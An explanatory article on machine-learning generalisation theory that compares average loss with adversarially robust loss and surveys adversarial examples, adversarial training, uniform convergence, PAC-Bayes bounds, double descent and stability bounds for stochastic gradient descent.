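# Generalisation of robust losses in neural networks, compared with average loss

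## What are average loss and robust loss?

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on new examples, not only on those used for training. Most of the theory concerns average performance, such as how often an image classifier will be wrong on a new photograph from the same source. Other work uses a stricter test, which counts the classifier as right on a photograph only if it is also right on every slightly altered version of that photograph. Neural networks with excellent average performance usually fail this test almost completely unless they are trained for it, and only part of the mathematics of average performance applies to the stricter test.

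### Average loss and the generalisation gap

A classifier f takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and outputs a label. A loss function, loss(f(x), y), measures how bad that output is when the correct label is y. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training usually uses a smoother substitute, such as cross-entropy, because an algorithm can follow its slope to lower values. Cross-entropy grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label.

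The usual assumption is that all examples (x, y) come independently from one distribution. The average loss of f, which statisticians also call its population risk, is the expected loss on a fresh example:

R(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

Researchers cannot compute R(f) exactly because they don't know the distribution, so they work from a sample. They fit the model to n training examples and hold out other examples as the test set. The training loss is the mean loss over the training examples, and the generalisation gap is R(f) minus the training loss. Experiments use the test loss to estimate R(f).

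R(f) is easy to estimate for a model fixed in advance. The model's zero-one losses on n independent examples are like n flips of the same biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample means, the chance that their mean differs from R(f) by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 test images, the error is below 1.4 percentage points with at least 95% probability, regardless of the size of the network or the images.

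The same argument fails for the training loss, because training uses the same examples to pick the model. Suppose a thousand classifiers choose between two labels by coin flip, and we keep the one that does best on ten training examples. With probability about 62%, at least one of the thousand gets all ten right. The classifier we keep then has a training loss of zero, though its average loss is one half. Training a network selects its weights from a far larger set, and a theory of generalisation has to explain why the selected network's low training loss is usually not due to chance.

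### Taking the worst case over small changes

The robust loss changes one thing in the definition. Let U(x), the perturbation set, contain all the versions of x that the model must still handle correctly. Then

R_U(f) = E[ max over x′ in U(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

Robust loss is the average loss over examples after an imaginary adversary has seen each one and replaced it with its most damaging version. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its treatment of neural networks on this formula and traces problems of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

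For images, the most common perturbation set contains every image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 possible settings within that limit, so U(x) contains up to 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. People barely notice changes this small, so the definition keeps the label y the same for every image in U(x).

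Since U(x) contains x itself, the robust loss is never lower than the average loss. With the zero-one loss, the robust loss is the share of examples whose perturbation set contains at least one error, and robust accuracy is the remaining share. "Robust" has an older meaning in statistics, where Huber's loss and similar losses are called robust because they reduce the influence of outliers in the data. Those losses don't involve a maximum over changed inputs. One can also take a worst case over groups in the data or over nearby distributions, in which case the maximum is outside the average.

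For one fixed model, estimating the robust loss is the same statistical problem as estimating the average loss. The maximum loss over U(x) is again 0 or 1 for each example (x, y), so Hoeffding's inequality still applies, and the enormous size of U(x) does not affect the bound. Ten thousand test images are therefore also enough to estimate the robust loss to within 1.4 percentage points, provided that someone can compute the maximum.

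The statistical problem arises when the model is chosen using the data. A class of models may be simple when judged by the labels it gives to single points, but much less simple when each model is scored at its worst point in a whole set. Training would then have more ways to fit the sample by luck. In practice, networks trained for a long time on the robust loss often show something similar, called robust overfitting, in which the robust loss rises on test images while it keeps falling on training images.

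### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier the maximum has an exact formula. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier output the sign of w·x, where w is its list of weights. The margin y(w·x) is positive exactly when the label is right. Now change every coordinate of x by at most ε. A change δ alters the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Each term is at its lowest, −ε|wᵢ|, when δᵢ equals −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), and since the coordinates do not constrain one another, a single δ reaches all these minima at once. The worst-case margin is therefore

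y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The margin falls by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights on every example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to write the worst-case logistic loss in closed form, as the ordinary logistic loss with the margin lowered by that amount. They also argued that neural networks are fragile mainly because they behave too much like linear models, in which tiny changes across many input dimensions can add up to a large change in the output.

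For example, suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 input coordinates between 0 and 1, weights of size 0.01 with mixed signs, and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The absolute weights sum to 30.72, so the worst change reduces the margin by 0.96, and an example with a margin of 0.5 ends up at −0.46. If each coordinate instead moves up or down by ε at random, the effects mostly cancel. The change in margin then has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the original margin of 0.5 is almost 29 standard deviations from zero. The worst change is √3072, or about 55, times as large as a typical random one. The general theorem for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) also includes a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension.

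The classifier in this example may still be a good one. A margin of 0.5 arises if each pixel is shifted toward the correct class by about four brightness levels, which is weak evidence from one pixel but reliable when combined across thousands. The adversary can shift each pixel by up to eight levels in the other direction, and these shifts add up in the same way.

The same happens with real images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST, a handwritten-digit benchmark. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after the worst change with ε = 0.25. This ε lets each pixel change by a quarter of its full range, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

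### How far apart the two losses are in trained networks

The discovery in neural networks came slightly before this linear account. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. Their optimiser balanced keeping the change small against lowering the loss on a chosen wrong label. They measured the size of a change as its root-mean-square per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had 0% training error and 1.64% test error. Changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

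Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused the same network to misclassify only 5% of images. Szegedy and colleagues also found that 51% of digits were still classified correctly under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left them hardly readable to a person.

They measured the 0% on the training images. This matters for what the result means, because it was not a generalisation failure in the sense of the gap. The network's robust loss was already terrible on data that it had fitted perfectly, since nothing in ordinary training penalises an error close to a training image. (The figure of 0.058 averages over distances that differ from image to image, so a fixed budget of that size would have spared some images.)

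Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then altered test images so that the first network misclassified all of them. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. But when they enlarged the same alterations from a size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally large noise. The two networks therefore shared many weak directions despite having no training examples in common, which is hard to explain as overfitting to one training set.

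A network can be right on more than 98% of test images even though nearly every one of them has a misclassified input very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that these bad inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that they lie near virtually every test case. They cannot literally be dense if the network's outputs vary continuously, because any correctly classified input with some margin has a small error-free ball around it. The looser claim, that errors are very rare but close to almost every input, has held up better and doesn't require unusual geometry.

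In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that if an input is at distance r from a flat decision boundary, a random point from the ball of radius s around the input lands on the wrong side with probability at most ½(1 − r²/s²)^(d/2). For 3,072 dimensions and s five times r, that is below 10⁻²⁷. They also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the typical pair, an attack succeeded on about 90% of test images, but 2,000 random changes, up to five times as large as the successful attack, produced an error on only 2.57% of those vulnerable images. This is still far above the bound for a flat boundary, so either the real boundaries bend at that scale or the attack missed some closer errors.

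Suppose a linear classifier is wrong on 1% of noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation 0.1 in each of 3,072 coordinates. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the nearest error is then only 0.23 from the image, although the noisy copies are about 5.54 away. They also searched for errors around test images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and found them at roughly the distances that the formula for linear classifiers predicts. This suggests that errors next to clean images are a consequence of ordinary errors on noisy ones.

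Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, reviewed the competing explanations for adversarial examples and found no consensus. They propose an explanation based on the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set spreads through about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class by the same measure. As a result, every image lies close to every class's set. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets with fewer dimensions, but this correlation doesn't establish whether shrinking the set would make a network robust.

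### Adversarial training, and what an attack can measure

The obvious remedy is to train on the robust loss itself. For a linear classifier, one can minimise the exact formula. A network has no such formula, and its loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input. Adversarial training therefore approximates the maximum by running an attack on each training example, then fits the network to the result. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which moves the input toward higher loss in small steps and returns it to the perturbation set whenever it leaves. In Mądry and colleagues' version for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, one update of the network goes as follows.

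1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random starting point within 8 brightness levels of the original in every pixel value.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Shift every pixel value by 2 levels in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Where a value now differs from the original by more than 8, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
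5. Repeat the gradient, the shift and the projection until the image has made seven moves.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The weight update treats the worst input as fixed, although changing the weights would also change that input. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the worst input is found exactly. Neither condition quite holds for a network, but in the experiments the loss on altered training images still fell steadily.

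Several small steps work better than one large one. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with a single step of size ε, which finds the true maximum for a linear model, and cut one network's error on such single-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger ε, networks trained this way handle single-step changes but have no resistance to the multi-step attack. Adversarial training with multi-step attacks is still used, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes adversarial training as the most effective way to make a network robust.

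An attack returns one point of U(x). The loss at that point cannot exceed the maximum over U(x), but it can fall short by an unknown amount. A measured robust loss is therefore a lower bound on the true one, and a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was right on 87.3% of unaltered test images, on 50.0% under a seven-step attack and on 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attack used more steps and twenty random restarts. For a handful of images they restarted the attack 100,000 times, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse inputs, though there could still be an isolated peak in the loss that all of them miss.

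Upper bounds on the damage also exist, but simple ones are very loose. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of an ImageNet network can stretch a change in its input, and the product of their eight bounds, almost 800,000, is too large to guarantee anything useful. So most robust accuracies in the literature come from attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with a fixed ensemble of strong attacks, including a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses accuracy under attack as the main measure of robustness.

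The shortfall also affects generalisation gaps, because a reported robust gap is the difference between two underestimates, one on test images and one on training images. If the attack comes closer to the true maximum on one set than on the other, the reported gap is too large or too small.

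## What explains how well average loss carries over to new data?

We can measure the generalisation gap in average loss with a test set, but explaining why the gap is small is much harder, and the explanation for large networks is still incomplete. The chosen model may have fitted the sample by luck, as in the coin-flip example. The oldest approach is to rule this out for all candidate models at once.

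### Bounding every model at once

Hoeffding's inequality holds for one fixed model. In a class of |H| models, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most |H| times as large, or 2|H|·exp(−2nt²). Set this equal to δ and solve for t. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the class satisfies

|R(f) − training loss of f| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Theorists call this guarantee uniform convergence. It covers all the models at once, so it also covers whichever one training selects. With δ = 0.05, the bound for the thousand coin-flip classifiers on ten examples is 0.73, and the lucky classifier's actual gap was 0.5. With 10,000 examples, the bound drops to 0.023.

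The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, but for a network even the logarithm is too large. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there are 2^(32 × 1,649,402) possible networks, the logarithm of which is about 36.6 million. The bound is then √(36.6 million / 100,000), or about 19. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, because the zero-one loss never exceeds 1. Storing one bit per parameter would still give 3.4. The network's real gap was about 0.14 without any regularisation, which means methods intended to prevent overfitting, such as penalties on large weights.

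For a class with infinitely many models, we count the different ways the class can label the sample, because models that label it identically have the same training loss. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for three points but not for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. The bound on the gap is then of order √(VC dimension / n). *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that, for problems with two labels, a class has uniform convergence over all distributions if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

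This theorem describes exactly what can be guaranteed for a class of models when nothing is known about the data, but it doesn't help much with neural networks. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) quotes a VC bound that grows as depth times width divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units and the 60,000 MNIST training images, that comes to about 21 before any constants, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

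### Networks that fit random labels

Training can use enough of a network's capacity to memorise random labels, so a limit on usable capacity probably doesn't explain how well average loss carries over to new data. Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one and trained a network with the same settings they used for the true labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and it got 85.75% of test images right.

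They found similar results on ImageNet, where a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Networks could also fit images made of pure noise. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Regularisation didn't explain the difference either. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped training images raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

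The experiment is close to a direct measurement of Rademacher complexity. For classifiers that output +1 or −1, this is

Rad = E[ max over f in the class of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class then satisfies

R(f) ≤ training loss + Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Rademacher complexity can be much smaller than the VC dimension would suggest, because it depends on the actual distribution of inputs. But if some network in the class matches any random signs perfectly, Rad is 1 and the bound is vacuous again. (CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the step to two labels is an inference, though an easy one.)

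These results rule out any explanation based only on the architecture and training settings, since both were the same for true and random labels. The explanation could still depend on which network training finds when the labels are true. The obvious candidate is that this network has small weights.

### Margins and the size of the weights

Take linear classifiers w·x whose weight vectors have length at most B, on inputs of length at most X. For given random signs, the best w points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so Rad equals B/n times the expected length of that sum. The signs make the vectors partly cancel, and the expected length is at most X√n. So Rad is at most BX/√n. To use this for classification, one also counts a training example as an error when its margin is below some chosen γ:

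R(f) ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2BX/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so a linear classifier with a billion inputs can have a small bound if it separates the training data by a wide margin with small weights.

Around 2017 several groups extended this to networks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one typical bound on the gap is

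(X · depth · √width) / (γ√n) × (product of the layers' norms) × (distance of the weights from their starting values)

where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch a vector, and the distance is measured relative to those norms. The product is a problem, because if each of 20 layers can double a vector's length, it already exceeds a million. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) names this exponential dependence on depth or layer norms as a frequent reason why such bounds are vacuous in practice.

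Nagarajan and Kolter found that generalisation bounds based on weight norms can grow with more data even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, each time until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. As n grew, the weights moved further from their starting values, the product of norms grew about in proportion to n, and the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of 3.3 and multiplies the bound by 6.6. They used one example per weight update, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a bound that grows with more data can't explain why more data improves the network.

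### A case where uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which the bounds fail even when they cover only the smallest class of networks that training produces, so covering too many networks is not the only reason such bounds can fail.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label, and D Gaussian noise coordinates, which are unrelated to it. A single pass of gradient descent from zero yields a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the n training inputs, each multiplied by its label. In this scaling, the signal contributes 4 to the margin of every example. The noise contributes about 32 on a training example, because the weights contain a copy of that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input, so its contribution is random, with standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000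 times n, that is about 1, so the signal nearly always outweighs the noise and the classifier generalises very well.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes each example's margin to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed set is just as typical a sample as the original, because Gaussian noise is as likely as its negative. Uniform convergence requires that on almost every sample, every classifier in the class has a training loss close to its average loss. This classifier has an average loss near 0 but a loss of 1 on the reversed sample. Excluding a small fraction of samples doesn't help, because nearly every training set has a reversed version that causes the same failure. The best possible uniform bound is therefore close to 1, even though every classifier in the class has a very small test error.

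They then produced the same effect in a trained network. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell them apart. They made a second set by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. This set has the same distribution as the training data, but the network misclassified every point in it.

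The theorem covers particular constructions without explicit regularisation, and it applies to bounds that control the difference in both directions. It doesn't show that uniform convergence fails for networks trained on photographs. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that it also doesn't contradict the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, because uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

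### Fitting noise without harm

The same linear example shows how a model can memorise wrong labels and still predict well. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples cancel part of the signal in the weights, and the signal's contribution to the margin on new examples falls from 4 to 3.2. On a mislabelled training example, the signal contributes 3.2 toward the true label, but the memorised noise contributes 32 toward the wrong one, so the classifier fits every wrong label. The memorised noise still has little effect on new examples, and if D is 1,000 times n, the classifier is right on more than 99% of them.

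In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly and its predictions are still close to the best possible. Often, fitting the noise does moderate damage instead, which is called "tempered" overfitting. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives the standard example, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. With plenty of data and 10% of all labels flipped, this rule disagrees with a new noisy label 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the best possible rule.

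In many experiments, test error falls as models grow, rises as they approach the size at which they can fit the training data exactly, and falls again beyond it. This pattern is called double descent. The classical picture is a U-shaped curve without the second fall, in which small models do badly because they miss real patterns and large ones do badly because they fit noise.

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n examples, p independent standard Gaussian inputs, and label noise of variance 1. When p is well below n, the noise adds p/(n − p − 1) to the expected test error. When p is larger than n, many solutions fit exactly, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, and the noise adds n/(p − n − 1). With 100 examples, the added error is 0.11 for 10 inputs, 10 for 90, 11 for 110 and 0.11 again for 1,000. Near p = n, there is little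 choice of solution, and fitting the noisy labels takes very large weights. When p is much larger than n, small weights are enough. However, the smallest-weight solution also spreads the true pattern across all the inputs, and with 1,000 inputs it recovers only a tenth of the pattern on average. For overfitting to be benign, the pattern has to lie in a few strong directions that survive this spreading, as the signal does in Nagarajan and Kolter's example.

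Networks show the same curve. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 32 times the original, with up to 20% of labels randomised. They also classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. This rule's error fell steadily with width, and the peak appeared only in how often the network's final layer disagreed with the rule. So near the threshold, the network had learned useful features, but its final layer used them badly.

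A low training loss isn't always needed either. Ranade and Sahai analyse linear regression with one strong input direction, of variance 100, and 50,000 weak ones of variance 1. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 1. A model that fits the training labels exactly needs 500 examples to reach a test error of about 0.25. The best weight vector that can be formed by combining the training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples, but it overshoots the training labels so far that predicting zero would fit them better.

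### Robustness as a premise

One well-known theorem sounds as if it belongs to the theory of robust loss, but it is about average loss. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of examples into K cells, fixed before seeing the data. They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example and another example share a cell, the learned model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. If the loss never exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

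|R(f) − training loss| ≤ ε + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

The proof splits the gap into two parts. The first comes from replacing a new example with a training example in the same cell, which changes the loss by at most ε. The second comes from small differences between each cell's share of the training examples and its true probability, and the square-root term bounds the total of these differences.

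Here R(f) is the ordinary average loss. The theorem assumes that the model is robust near its training examples, but it cannot show that the model will be robust near new ones. A new image may fall into a cell with no training examples, where the assumption does not apply, or lie so close to a border that a small change moves it into such a cell.

The bound is also hard to use. Splitting the range of each CIFAR-10 pixel value in half gives K = 2^3072 cells, and n has to be larger than K. With fewer, larger cells, ε reaches its maximum as soon as one cell contains both a correctly classified training example and an error. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, used 10,000 cells for 20 ImageNet networks and got values between 1.34 and 1.53 from an improved version of the theorem, all vacuous. Their own tightest bound, which uses the mean loss in each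 cell, gave 0.44 to 0.63, compared with real error rates of 0.16 to 0.30. But they estimated those means from labelled validation images, which they could have used to measure the average loss directly.

### Bounds with non-trivial numbers

The parameter count gave a useless bound because it treated all networks alike. PAC-Bayes theory lets some count for more. Before seeing the data, choose a prior P, a set of weights over models that adds up to 1, and give each model f the share P(f) of the allowed failure probability δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the argument from Hoeffding's inequality then gives

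R(f) ≤ training loss + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If the prior favours models with short descriptions, ln(1/P(f)) is roughly 0.69 times the length of the compressed model in bits. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap is below 1 only if the model compresses to less than about 18 kilobytes. The CIFAR-10 network in the calculation above takes up 6.6 megabytes.

The general form covers a random model drawn from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data:

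average of R(f) over Q ≤ average training loss over Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If the network tolerates noise in its weights, Q can be broad, which makes the divergence smaller. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this to bound the error of an MNIST network at about 17%, when its test error was about 2.5%. By 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reduced such a bound to 2.3%, with a test error of 1.4%. These guarantees apply to networks with random noise in their weights, not to the ordinary networks people use. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) obtains non-trivial MNIST bounds without compressing the weights or setting aside data to choose the prior. It takes the prior from a training method that limits the influence of any single example.

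Göring and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 12.4% on the error of an unmodified CIFAR-10 network whose test error was 4.3%. They split the training data into five parts and trained a second network on four of them. On the fifth part, they measured how often the nearest-neighbour rule was wrong (5.7%) and how often it disagreed with the second network (1.8%). They also measured how often the two networks disagreed on unlabelled test images (1.2%). These three rates, plus allowances for chance, add up to 12.4%. An ordinary test set would give a tighter bound of about 5.7% by Hoeffding's inequality, but this method shows where the error comes from. When Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart inside the network, training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell toward chance.

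Language models have an advantage here because they train on far more data per parameter. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-trivial bounds for pretrained language models, but the models had to be compressed so much that they wrote ungrammatical text. The sample size in those bounds was the number of documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counted tokens, the word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. This gave non-trivial bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, with each parameter rounded to a few bits.

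*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The model stores only 0.15 bits per training token, and its loss on new data exceeds its training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). If the training loss is about 2, the loss on new data is at most about 3.8. That is equivalent to guessing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss and 50,000 for uniform guessing over the whole vocabulary.

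Both token-based bounds apply only to new next tokens after contexts that were in the training data, so they don't cover the new contexts that users supply. Other bounds are only slightly better than random guessing. For GPT-2 Small, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

### What is still unexplained

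Most of these bounds start from a property of the trained network, such as compressibility, and show that a small gap follows. They don't explain why training produces networks with that property. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why a model's complexity is low, and Göring and colleagues leave open how gradient descent creates the clean arrangement of classes that their bound measures. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reviews attempts to take more account of the training process by bounding the gap only over the region of weights that training visits. Theorists have also studied how much the result of gradient descent depends on any single training example.

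A popular answer is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this answer is appealing because of the classical theory, whose theorems concern simple classes of models. They argue that no theorem similarly links good generalisation to small weights or a short description, which are properties of a single model. The prior-weighted bound is tighter for models with short descriptions, but only relative to a prior chosen in advance, so someone still has to explain why that prior suits real data.

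The proposed measures are also unreliable in experiments. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) show that a small change in learning rate or optimiser that barely affects performance can change whether a common measure based on weight norms rises or falls with more data. Partly for such reasons, some researchers have stopped looking for guarantees. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a growing body of work in which researchers try to predict typical performance accurately, much as physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without tracking each particle.

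## Does longer training help or harm average loss?

For average loss, longer training usually helps or makes little difference, but the best-known bound for training by gradient descent gets worse with every step. That bound comes from studying the training procedure instead of the finished network. If replacing any one training example barely changes the trained network, the network should do about as well on new examples as on the training examples.

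### From stability to a bound on the gap

Let A(S) be the model that a training procedure A produces from the training set S. The procedure has uniform stability ε_stab if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for any example z,

E[ loss of A(S) at z − loss of A(S′) at z ] ≤ ε_stab

The expectation is over random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied it to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training networks.

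Stability bounds the expected generalisation gap. Suppose we train a model on n examples and draw one more example, z. The model's expected loss at z is its average loss. If we then replace one of the training examples with z and train again, the second model's expected loss at z is the expected training loss, because z is now a training example like any other. The difference between these two expected losses is the expected generalisation gap, and it is at most ε_stab because the two training sets differ in only one example.

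The argument doesn't use the number of models in the class, so the size of the network doesn't directly affect the bound. However, the bound covers only the expected gap, and an unlucky training set can still produce a larger one.

### Two runs that differ in one example

At each step t, stochastic gradient descent picks a random training example and moves the weights a little way downhill on its loss:

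w_{t+1} = w_t − α_t · (gradient of the loss on that example)

Here α_t is the step size, or learning rate. Hardt and colleagues imagine running this update on S and on S′ from the same starting weights and with the same random choices. They assume moving the weights by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. They also assume, for now, that the loss is a smooth convex function of the weights, meaning it curves upward like a bowl. Each step then has one of two effects on the distance between the two weight vectors.

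- With probability 1 − 1/n, the step uses an example that both sets contain. Both runs move downhill on the same bowl, and the distance doesn't grow.
- With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run moves by at most α_t·L, so the distance grows by at most 2α_t·L.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2α_t·L/n per step. Adding up the steps, and multiplying by L to turn a distance into a difference in loss, gives

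ε_stab ≤ (2L²/n) · Σ α_t

With L = 1, a step size of 0.01, 50,000 examples and 500,000 steps (ten passes over the data), the bound is 0.2. After a hundred passes it is 2, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

The first case needs smoothness as well as convexity. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes between any two points by at most β times the distance between them. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, a step multiplies the distance between the runs by |1 − α_t·h|. For a convex β-smooth loss, h lies between 0 and β, so this factor is at most 1 as long as α_t ≤ 2/β. Without smoothness, a step can move the runs further apart. For example, the loss |w| is convex but has a kink at zero. With a step size of 0.01, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows ninefold.

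The bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, so halving them allows twice as many steps. Longer training with smaller steps can even improve the overall guarantee, because it also lowers the training loss. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best weights for the training set. For a step size chosen to suit T, and with the weights averaged over the run, Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected average loss exceeds the lowest possible training loss by at most

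(DL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T)

The second factor is 1.73 after one pass and falls toward 1.41 as T grows.

Weight decay can remove the dependence on time. It penalises large weights, which gives a convex loss a curvature of at least some γ > 0 in every direction. With a small constant step size α, each step on a shared example then shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − αγ. This shrinkage eventually balances the growth from the differing example, and the bound becomes 2L²/(γn) for any number of steps. With γ = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is 0.004. The bound without weight decay exceeds this value after 10,000 steps.

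### The burn-in period

A network's loss is not convex in its weights. Where the curvature is negative, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + α_t·β. With β = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, 500,000 such steps could multiply an early difference by a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Hardt and colleagues limit this growth in two ways. They assume that the step size shrinks at least as fast as c/t for some constant c, which reduces the total growth between steps t₀ and T to about (T/t₀)^(βc). They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until the differing example first comes up, which they call the burn-in period. The chance that it comes up within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it does, they assume the worst, a difference in loss of 1. If it doesn't, the runs begin to separate only after step t₀, when the steps are already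 small. Together this gives

ε_stab ≤ t₀/n + (2L² / (β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc)

A late t₀ makes the first term large and an early one makes the second term large. The best choice gives

ε_stab ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc)) / (n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1))

so the bound grows with training time as T^(βc/(βc+1))/n.

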